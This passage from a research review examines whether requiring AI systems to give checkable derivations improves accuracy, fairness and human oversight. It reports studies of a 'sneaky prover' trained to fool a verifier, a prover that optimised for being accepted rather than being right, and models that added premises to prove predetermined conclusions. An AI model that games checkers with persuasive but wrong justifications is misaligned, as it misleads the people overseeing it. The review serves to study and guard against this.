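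Over several rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Its flaws also became subtler, such as a single wrong step in turning words into equations. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

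The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, regardless of correctness, and the prover's accuracy could fall below 20%. Any developer who trains a model to get its derivations accepted may face the same risk, because the easiest derivations to get accepted may belong to wrong answers. Training the verifier on these failures usually delayed the collapse, and with the larger verifiers it eventually stopped happening within a training run.

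Models that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correct answers wrote solutions that people found hard to judge within a 45-second limit. Training the prover to write for a checker in the game kept solutions readable, but it solved only about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*.

One suggestion for avoiding the legibility tax is to have a second model rewrite the first model's working as a readable proof. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver for correctness, then leave it unchanged. A translator learns to rewrite the solver's solutions to convince a verifier while keeping the final answer, and a sneaky translator learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

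| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with separate translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and to convince | 22.3% |

The separate translator removed the tax almost completely in this test. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because Kim and Lee did not let the joint model reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could explain part of its low score. They used small models from 2023 and 2024, with Llama-2-7b as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They observed that the rewritten solutions were shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people find them easier to check.

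Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, and theirs was faithful in 99.8% of cases. But the translator's text doesn't have to describe how the solver reached that answer, so a user could mistake a rationalisation for the solver's own reasoning.

The solver is also wrong 43% of the time, and a translator that keeps its answers has to justify the wrong ones too. Kim and Lee know the right answers during training, and they penalise the translator for writing convincing solutions when the solver is wrong. In use, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so only the verifier can stop those solutions from reaching the user. The 56.9% accuracy over all answers doesn't show how many wrong answers the verifier would stop.

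### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation can also pass a test by revealing the answer without supporting it. Many explanation methods show the user a few features of the input, and researchers often score them by how well another model can predict the answer from those features alone. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine a method that explains pneumonia diagnoses by showing the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if a cold is likely. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell the diagnosis from which feature is shown.

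*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is the sum of the two features.

| First feature | Second feature | What the explanation shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
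| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

If all you know is that the first feature is 1, the sum could be 1 or 2. But this explainer shows the first feature only when both are 1, so a model that has learned its habits answers 2 every time. The explanations allow perfect predictions while hiding five of the eight values. Oosterhuis and colleagues say that an explainer leaks the label if

p(y | shown values) ≠ p(y | shown values, and the explainer chose to show them).

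(Leakage through graded concept scores is a similar problem inside a model.)

This also happens by accident. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied L2X, a method that trains an explainer and a predictor together. The explainer learned to encode a handwritten digit in the position of a single pixel, from which the predictor named the digit with 96.0% accuracy. To detect this, the researchers trained a separate model, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels hidden, so it could not learn the code. Given L2X's single pixels, EVAL-X got 11.4% right, barely better than guessing among ten digits. It got 86.7% right with the selections of another explainer, whose predictor had also learned from random pixels. Two radiologists almost always ranked that explainer's explanations of chest X-rays first of four.

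EVAL-X can miss subtler cases. Puli and colleagues describe a label that depends on three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label matches a with 90% probability, and if c is 0, it matches b with 90% probability. An explainer that shows a in the first case and b in the second hides c, although c determines which of the two the label is likely to match. If c is unknown, a or b alone matches the label with 70% probability, while c alone predicts the label no better than a coin toss. EVAL-X therefore scores this explainer higher than one that always shows c and encodes nothing. Puli and colleagues prove that their own score, STRIPE-X, always ranks explanations that don't encode the label above those that do. They also prove that two older tests, ROAR and FRESH, can give a perfect score to an explanation that encodes the label. When they applied STRIPE-X to language models' explanations of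 movie reviews, they found encoding in those as well.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) builds explanations to cheat the benchmarks. One method picks words typical of the predicted label, without examining how the model made its prediction. The resulting explanations, 10 to 100 tokens long, still passed EVAL-X.

The simplest way for a written explanation to leak the answer is to repeat it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A good explanation is that he is a person and people can ride horses. The table gives average scores for four kinds of explanation on a set of such questions. The older score measures how much an explanation improves another model's accuracy.

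| Explanation | Older score | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.138 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts, plus "The answer is True" | 0.406 | 0.119 |
| "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" | 0.376 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.406 | 0.038 |

The older score rates an explanation that only states the answer almost three times as high as one that gives reasons. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" is an explanation of this kind, and it has the same flaw as GPT-5's 59 proofs that assumed their conclusions. To avoid rewarding such explanations, RORA uses a small model to find the words that give the answer away, rewrites them to suit other answers, and trains its evaluator to ignore whatever changes.

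An explanation can also favour an answer by leaving things out. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that methods which explain a chosen answer tend to omit evidence against it. Their example is a hospital note that a patient "denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the chance of readmission might be 55%, but without the word "denies" it might appear to be 80%. C's derivation from R1 likewise includes a good income and a clean record, both true, but leaves out debts that take half of the income.

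### What a designer can do about it

In most of these failures, whoever chose the premises or the evidence already knew the answer they had to support. To prevent this, the designer can settle the rules and the facts before anyone knows the proposed answer. At the lender, the person who reads B's bank statements for signs of steady work should not know that the network proposed approving B. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose an explainer that follows this principle strictly. It chooses each feature to show using only the values already shown, and they prove that it can't leak a label or a hidden feature, because it has no access to them.

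Software has to enforce the order. Kim and colleagues only instructed GPT-5 to leave the premises unchanged, whereas a program that rejected any proof with new premises would have blocked all 107 additions. That check would not have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which had access to the conclusion while it was translating. A stricter design would have the model translate the premises without access to the conclusion. Some sound arguments would then fail because the premises and conclusion were translated into different terms, so the system would withhold more correct answers.

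The system should also look for a derivation of the opposite answer, using the same rules and facts and as much effort. This exposes C's conflict and the story about James. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applies this idea to 626 mathematics problems that each have one right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the problem's translation into Lean must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol translated them and 5.4% when open-weight models did. Two judges agreed that 83.1% of the flagged translations were inaccurate. Both initially accepted another 17 translations, but reversed their verdicts when they learned that two answers had passed.

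Testing both directions is especially useful when a model may add premises. Asked to support a loan for B, it might add that anyone who earns 34,000 can afford a small loan. Asked to oppose the loan, it might add that nobody who earns 34,000 should borrow. If a judge would accept either premise, neither derivation is evidence about B. However, the test misses errors that favour only one side, such as the one in DeepSeek-R1's version of the medal problem, which proves the conclusion but not its negation.

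Added premises therefore need limits. Banning them all would exclude the rule that connects Tokyo with the Olympics, which most readers would accept. A solver can at least reject the worst additions with two tests. If the conclusion follows from the added premises alone, it has been assumed rather than proved. If all the premises can't be true together, the proof may rest on a contradiction. These tests would cover the 59 assumed conclusions and the 12 contradictions, but a person would still have to judge the general knowledge and the invented facts.

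Requiring every added premise to be a general rule helps, because people can then test it on other cases. The lender could check the rule "anyone who earns 34,000 can afford a small loan" against its repayment records. In mathematics, people can often replace an added premise with a proof. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean project that proved the published results it relied on, one at a time, until it no longer had to assume any of them.

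Every premise that the lender accepts for future use enlarges its rule base, which raises the chance that the system can justify a wrong answer. This chance was a guess in the example with 20 rules, but the lender can measure it. It can take old applications whose right answer it now knows, ask the system to derive the wrong one, and count how often it succeeds.

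## What rejection costs in coverage and accuracy

The lender can use the same past applications to measure how much accuracy or coverage it loses by requiring a derivation. The loss depends on the design. If the lender replaces its network with rules, the rules may get more cases wrong than the network did. If it keeps the network and releases only the answers that have a derivation, those answers are the same as before, and the loss comes from the answers it withholds.

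### Errors on the withheld cases

Somebody still has to decide about the applicants who get no answer. Let c be the coverage, s the selective accuracy, and f the accuracy of the *fallback*, meaning whoever handles the withheld cases. The total error rate is

c(1 − s) + (1 − c)(1 − f).

Suppose the network is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the requirement lets through 600 answers, of which 570 (95%) are right. Of the 400 answers it withholds, 330 are right.

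| Who decides the 400 withheld cases | Errors on the 600 | Errors on the 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network (no requirement) | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| A loan officer who is right on 75% | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| A loan officer who is right on 82.5% | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| A loan officer who is right on 90% | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The requirement reduces errors only if the officer is right on more than 82.5% of the 400 withheld cases, which is the network's own accuracy on them. The network's 95% accuracy on the other 600 applicants doesn't affect this comparison, because they get the same answers with or without the requirement. An officer who is right about 85% of all applicants may still fall below 82.5% on the withheld cases, which are harder than average for the network and perhaps for people too.

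The better a system is at picking out the network's mistakes, the less accurate the officer has to be on the withheld cases. If the system withheld 400 answers at random, it would catch about 40 of the 100 errors, and the officer would have to be right more than 90% of the time. If the 400 included all 100 errors, the officer would only have to beat 75%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between real and ideal systems into five parts, one of which is *ranking error*, or putting cases in the wrong order. A justification requirement is prone to this error because it isn't designed to rank cases by how likely the network is to be wrong.

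The same calculation can be applied to published results. The German Credit figures imply that the classifier was right in about 60% of the cases where it withheld an answer, and a competent loan officer might well do better. For the answers that failed VeriCoT's check, a fallback would have to be right more than 61% of the time on logic puzzles and more than 79% of the time on tax questions, so withholding answers is much harder to defend for tax.

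The lender can also use the formula to compare its two designs. Rules that answer every applicant with 88% accuracy would make 120 errors and need no loan officer. The network with the requirement would make fewer errors if the officer were right on more than 77.5% of the withheld cases.

### Withholding predictions with poor explanations

Stradiotti and colleagues built a system that withholds predictions with poor explanations, which a second model learns to recognise. The explanations here are feature scores, not derivations. In the main tests, a good explanation had to reflect the predicting model's behaviour, stay consistent when the method explained the same prediction again, and weight the features sensibly. The researchers simulated the human part of this judgement, using clinical guidelines for the two medical datasets.

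The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that the second model ranks a random good explanation above a random poor one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across five datasets, the scores ranged from 0.67 for predicting whether breast cancer patients need surgery to 0.99 for COMPAS. The predictor's own confidence was a poor substitute for the second model. On a dataset for distinguishing sleep from waking, it scored 0.24, meaning that more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

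The researchers then asked people who knew football to rate explanations of 1,050 predictions about whether a shot would become a goal. Five people rated each explanation. The second model scored 0.64 on these ratings and the predictor's confidence scored 0.46. The 0.64 may be slightly too high, because the researchers had removed the explanations on which the raters disagreed most.

The method does not try to make the released predictions more accurate. If a model's confidence barely predicts how people will rate its explanations, withholding predictions with badly rated explanations may resemble withholding at random, and the fallback would then have to be nearly as good as the predictor is on average. The best reason to withhold them anyway is that a poor explanation may be the only warning that the model relies on a shortcut before that shortcut stops working.

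### Answers that survive a challenge

For questions with no agreed rule base, a second language model can replace the checker. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had a prover answer multiple-choice questions and support each answer with three to five separate claims. A verifier had up to 12 turns to accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest claim. When challenged, the prover could defend the claim or change its answer. The system counted an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

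The claims are in ordinary English and the verifier can be wrong, so the verifier's acceptance is not a proof, as Lean's would be. Sedoc and colleagues therefore measured how accurate the accepted answers were. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The last row is for a method with no verifier, in which the model answers each question eight times and the system accepts only unanimous answers.

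| Prover | Verifier | Coverage | Accuracy if accepted | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, told to challenge first | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |
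| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None, eight answers agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

The last column gives the accuracy a fallback must exceed on the rejected questions to reduce errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accepted answers were right 97.3% of the time with either verifier, but the verifiers differed in what they rejected. Flash-Lite mostly rejected correct answers, so a fallback would have to be right on more than 90.7% of those questions. GPT-5.5-pro rejected fewer answers, and a larger share of them were wrong, but it required about 29 model calls per question instead of four.

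Debating a verifier was not clearly better than asking the same question repeatedly. Sonnet's unanimous answers covered more questions than the stricter version of the debate and were slightly more accurate, but they took eight calls instead of about six. The two methods catch different mistakes, and accuracy was 96.3% on the 54% of questions that passed both tests.

When the verifier is weak, the answers it accepts can be right less often than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, Sonnet was right on 15.2% of the answers that passed Haiku's check and on 22.3% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better: 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. But even with this pair,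 the accepted answers were right less often than the rest in engineering, which had only 25 questions. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but the same reversal could happen wherever the questions go beyond what the verifier knows.

### The dispute over accuracy and interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether replacing the network entirely with rules has to reduce accuracy. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth, and considers a smooth trade-off unusual when the features are meaningful, as age and past offences are. Rudin also thinks the belief sustains itself, because researchers who expect a loss don't try to build an interpretable model. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, accept that interpretable models sometimes match black boxes, but hold that they are more often less accurate on complicated tasks, because they have to stay simple while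 black boxes are trained only to predict accurately.

The best evidence for Rudin comes from *additive models*, which give each feature a curve and add up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. A loan score might be

b + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(income, debts),

where b is a constant and a person can plot each f. A popular version is the explainable boosting machine. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that it is competitive on standard datasets with random forests and with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. In a comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets by Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, it was the strongest method overall. However, they included no black boxes, so their results can't show what interpretability costs.

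It is also doubtful whether people can use these curves to check a model. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the terms for pairs of inputs are often too irregular to compare with expert knowledge, and restricts each one to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, the simplified models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs, and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

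An additive model would not satisfy the lender's requirement as it stands. A checker can confirm that an applicant's points add up to an approval, but few loan officers could defend the premise that "an income of 41,000 is worth 0.37 points". The evidence for if-then rules is weaker. FERL's largest version scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower than random forests. Billa and colleagues found that trees optimised to be small were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones and took about a hundred times as long to train.

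Meanwhile, black-box models have improved. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 tabular tasks, found that newer neural networks match or beat boosted trees such as XGBoost. Some of these networks are *tabular foundation models*, which learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. *TabTune* (2025) puts their usual advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one of these models, TabPFN, averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, and XGBoost averaged 0.828. A lender whose additive model only matches XGBoost might be giving up 20 to 40 correct answers per 1,000. However, these averages come from different collections of data, and the gap on any one dataset could be zero.

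The gap depends on how the features combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker when the outcome depends on many features acting together. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for elderly patients who have weak kidneys and take a certain other medicine. A rule with three conditions describes this exactly, but an additive model that sums curves for single features and pairs cannot. Rules, however, do badly when many features each contribute a little.

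Rudin's case for interpretable models is hardest to make for images and language. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Concept bottleneck models try to do this, though some of their accuracy may come from leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. For language, Steerling-8B performed somewhat worse than comparable models, and training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate than training it only for correctness, although neither system had to answer from explicit rules.

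### Rules for some cases and a black box for the rest

Wang and Lin propose a compromise, a *hybrid model* that applies simple rules first and sends a case to the black box only if no rule matches. Even if the black box is the most accurate model overall, the rules may do just as well on part of the data. Wang and Lin call the share of cases that the rules handle the model's *transparency*. If the lender withheld the black box's answers, transparency would equal coverage.

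In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023), Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji adapted CORELS to this task and called the result HybridCORELS. The user sets a minimum transparency, and the program searches for the best list of rules that reaches it. In one version, the black box is trained first, so the program can choose rules that correct the black box's mistakes. In the other, the program chooses the rules first, and the black box is then trained with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. In the main experiments, a mistake on one of those cases counted about 2.7 times as much as a mistake on a case the rules handled.

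One of the resulting models predicts whether people in Texas have a job:

- If the person is older and female, predict no job.
- Otherwise, if the person is a husband or wife and has no disability, predict a job.
- Otherwise, if the person is older and native-born, predict no job.
- Otherwise, if the person is the household's reference person and has no disability, predict a job.
- Otherwise, ask the black box.

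The four rules handle 73.0% of the test cases, and the whole model is right 73.7% of the time. Ferry and colleagues found that, on this dataset and on one about income, HybridCORELS could reach a transparency of about 70% with the same accuracy as the black box alone, for each of three kinds of black box. In the version that trains the black box first, the black box's answers to the remaining cases don't change, so equal overall accuracy means the rules were as accurate as the black box on the cases they handled.

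On the COMPAS records, some hybrids were more accurate than the black box alone. One, which puts three rules in front of a random forest, handles 42.7% of defendants by rule and is right 68.1% of the time. Two of its rules predict no rearrest, one for people aged 30 or over with no prior offences and the other for those with one to three. The CORELS list described earlier predicted no rearrest only when none of its rules applied. The improvement probably comes from less overfitting, since simple rules can't fit chance patterns in the training data.

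A strict justification requirement would withhold every answer the black box gives after the last "otherwise", which is 27% of the answers in the employment model and 57% in the COMPAS model. The comparison with the black box's accuracy would then hold only if a person did as well as the black box on those cases.

Ferry and colleagues used AdaBoost, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, so it is uncertain whether the 70% figure would hold with current black boxes. A tabular foundation model that is 2 to 4 points better overall might also be better on the cases the rules handle, and the rules would then lower accuracy. A hybrid's gain also depends on how weak its black box is. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) combines learned rules with black boxes on medical data. The rules raised one classifier's accuracy from 72.6% to 94.0%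 on an autism screening dataset, but they barely helped random forests on some datasets.

In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) retrained HybridCORELS and two older methods on data from the same three sources. They were more interested in which people the rules cover, and they mainly compared hybrids of similar transparency with each other, so their results do little to confirm or refute the 70% figure.

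### Who goes without a justified answer

Coverage is rarely even across different kinds of questions. In the test on science questions, GPT-5.4 and its verifier accepted answers to 70% of the physics questions but only 16% of the chemistry questions. If a lender used such a system, coverage could differ in a similar way between groups of applicants.

Learned rules tend to leave out rare cases because each rule must reduce error enough to justify adding it. With λ = 0.01, CORELS will never add a rule just for a group that makes up 0.8% of the training data, even if the list gets every member of that group wrong. Lowering λ doesn't fully solve the problem. In the hybrid experiments, the programs could choose from at most 300 rules, each of which had to match at least 1% of cases. People in small groups can still benefit from a general rule, as the seasonal fisherman does from R1, but nobody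 has looked for a rule that suits them.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure the difference in coverage between the groups the rules cover most and least. If the rules cover 80% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.3. In several of their experiments the gap came close to 1, meaning the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. On the COMPAS records, one of the older methods generally covered African-American defendants less often than other defendants. The gaps were usually largest when the rules and the black box each handled a substantial share of cases.

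Chance also plays a part. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 random resamples of the data and kept those with almost the same accuracy. If q is the share of these models in which a rule covers a certain person, the arbitrariness of that person's treatment is

1 − 2|q − ½|.

The measure is 0 for someone whom the rules always or never cover, and 1 for someone whom they cover in half the models. Many people had high values when the rules handled some cases and the black box handled the rest. A hybrid model gives these people an answer either way, but if every answer had to come from explicit rules, chance in the sampling could determine whether they got one.

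The researchers reduced the gap between groups with barely any change in accuracy or the number of rules. They set HybridCORELS to reject any list of rules with a gap above 0.05 in the training data, and the gaps on new cases also shrank. The treatment of individuals remained about as arbitrary as before.

Withholding answers from some people can also widen the gap in accuracy between groups among those who do get an answer. Lenders and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues, which showed that withholding answers can improve overall accuracy while harming some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes this to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups, and adds that accuracy may even fall for groups that already have the worst results. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

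| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Accuracy with no answers withheld | 90% | 75% |
| Answers withheld | 160 | 80 |
| Withheld answers that were wrong | 56 | 18 |
| Coverage | 80% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy | 96.3% | 73.3% |

Accuracy across both groups rises from 87% to 92.6%. The smaller group loses twice as large a share of its answers as the larger group, and its remaining answers are less accurate than before. This can happen if the network has learned patterns that fit the larger group and is overconfident when it applies them to the smaller one.

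*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a method that withholds fewer answers from people in small subgroups by deciding their cases consistently with the broader subgroups they belong to. This can repeat the original mistake if the broader pattern doesn't fit them.

An institution may also prefer not to fix the problem. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution deliberately withholds decisions from people it would rather not serve and gives uncertainty as the reason. A missing rule could serve as the same kind of excuse. For example, a lender that didn't want to serve freelancers could avoid writing a rule that covers them, so that its model would abstain on their applications instead of declining them.

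The fallback can make the difference between groups larger or smaller. In the table, the network was right on 65% of the withheld answers in the larger group and 77.5% of those in the smaller one. If a loan officer decided these cases and was right 70% of the time in both groups, total errors would fall slightly, from 130 to 128. Errors in the larger group would fall from 80 to 72, but those in the smaller group would rise from 50 to 56. The lender would notice this only if it calculated the total error separately for each group.

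## Whether required justifications improve human oversight

Supporters of the requirement also expect derivations to help people oversee the system, which means noticing its mistakes and stopping or reversing them. Suppose the lender's loan officers see each proposed answer with its derivation before the letter goes out. The argument that this improves oversight has four premises:

1. The officers read the derivations.
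2. They can tell a bad derivation from a good one.
3. A derivation bears on whether the answer is right, or on whether the system reached it properly.
4. Cases without a derivation go to someone competent.

If all four hold, the officers should catch mistakes they would miss if they saw only the answers. A program has already checked the steps, so a bad derivation usually has a false premise or applies a rule to a case the rule's writers did not foresee.

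### Whether people read the derivations

An officer has little reason to read derivations carefully when the system is usually right. If 570 of 600 released answers are correct, an officer who approves them all unread will be right 19 times out of 20 and will look competent.

Showing people evidence doesn't guarantee that they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that lists each claim in a language model's answers about research papers with the evidence for it. In a test with 26 people, participants said they trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on its answers didn't differ significantly.

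Reviewers' experience may affect how they check a system's output. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) analysed screen recordings of 12 clinicians using a system that predicts patients' risks. The nine senior clinicians moved back and forth along the patient's history and inspected individual data points, while the three junior ones relied more on the system's summary. Twelve people are too few to establish a pattern, but a lender that assigns checking to its newest staff should be concerned that they may also rely more on the summary.

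The best reply is that software can make reading hard to avoid. A's derivation uses two facts, and the system could withhold the letter until an officer has compared each with the payslip and the credit record. People do seem to benefit from going through the steps. When *LeanSide*, which translates students' proofs into Lean, marked a doubtful proof as verified, the student's confidence rose substantially only after the student had checked that each translated step had the intended meaning. However, the students already knew what their own steps were supposed to mean, whereas a loan officer has to check A's income against documents. Doing this for a derivation with 40 premises could take longer than assessing the loan from scratch.

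### Whether people can spot a bad one

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had made people more accurate, the AI was better at the task than the people it advised. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51.1% right, people with the AI's help got 74.6%, and the AI alone got 87.0%. People may have improved simply by agreeing with the AI more often, and the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

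Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, who either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

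The law-school questions come closest to the lender's case, because the explanations were short logical arguments. One of the researchers prepared them, including arguments for the wrong options. An argument for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with the beer reviews. With the book reviews, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise those mistakes unaided.

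*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. Some participants saw only the claim, some saw it with ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw it with a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

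| What people saw | People's accuracy where ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and passages | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Overall, people were almost equally accurate with explanations (74%) and with passages (73%), but they took one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When asked how they had decided, many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

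This study used a model from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their explanations may also be more convincing when they are wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but could rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The participants were in five groups of 25.

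| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

The results of Palod and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them. Showing people an argument for the answer raised their acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8, so it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could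 be due to chance.

Other recent experiments also found that explanations make people accept more right answers without making them better at rejecting wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, not a significant difference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people less likely to reject wrong suggestions, and that novices trusted the AI too much while experts trusted it too little.

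Nearly all of these explanations were in ordinary English, and no program had checked them. The strongest defense of derivations is that a checker would remove some misleading explanations before anyone saw them. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict the claim. A checker would reject that step because 14 is more than 13.

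But every wrong answer that got through would then have a valid derivation, so an officer would have to find the false premise in an argument with no other flaws. Labeling the derivation as verified by a program might also make the officer less suspicious. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that, in user studies, explanations in the form of rules often increased people's reliance on predictions, including wrong ones.

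The way a justification is presented can help people check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who saw a model's reasoning as an interactive graph identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for people who saw ordinary step-by-step text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or when the answer came with sources. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, explanations that picked out the relevant evidence and showed how it supported the verdict did not make people rely more on wrong advice. A derivation could provide both visible reasoning steps and evidence if each premise linked to the document it came from.

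Showing people arguments for and against an answer is another promising approach. In the Palod study, people who saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers. Si and colleagues also found that this reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but overall it did no better than giving people the passages. For C, the officer would see the argument for approval under R1 next to the argument for declining under R3, and would at least know that the rules conflict.

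Expertise probably helps too, though the evidence is thin. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. In these experiments, lay people became more inclined to follow the AI when they saw explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The paper also notes that explanations tend to change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

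### What people can verify with a derivation

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a theory of why explanations so often fail to help. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. (This works in only one direction, since a blocked path doesn't show that the maze has no way through.)

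Fok and Weld reviewed results for 29 tasks to see whether people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation made the answer easy to verify. It happened in only three of the other 24, and it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. The results were already public when Fok and Weld made these judgements, which may have influenced them, but the maze example is hard to dispute. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that explanations also need to give people information they lack. It reanalysed two older experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained hardly any new information.

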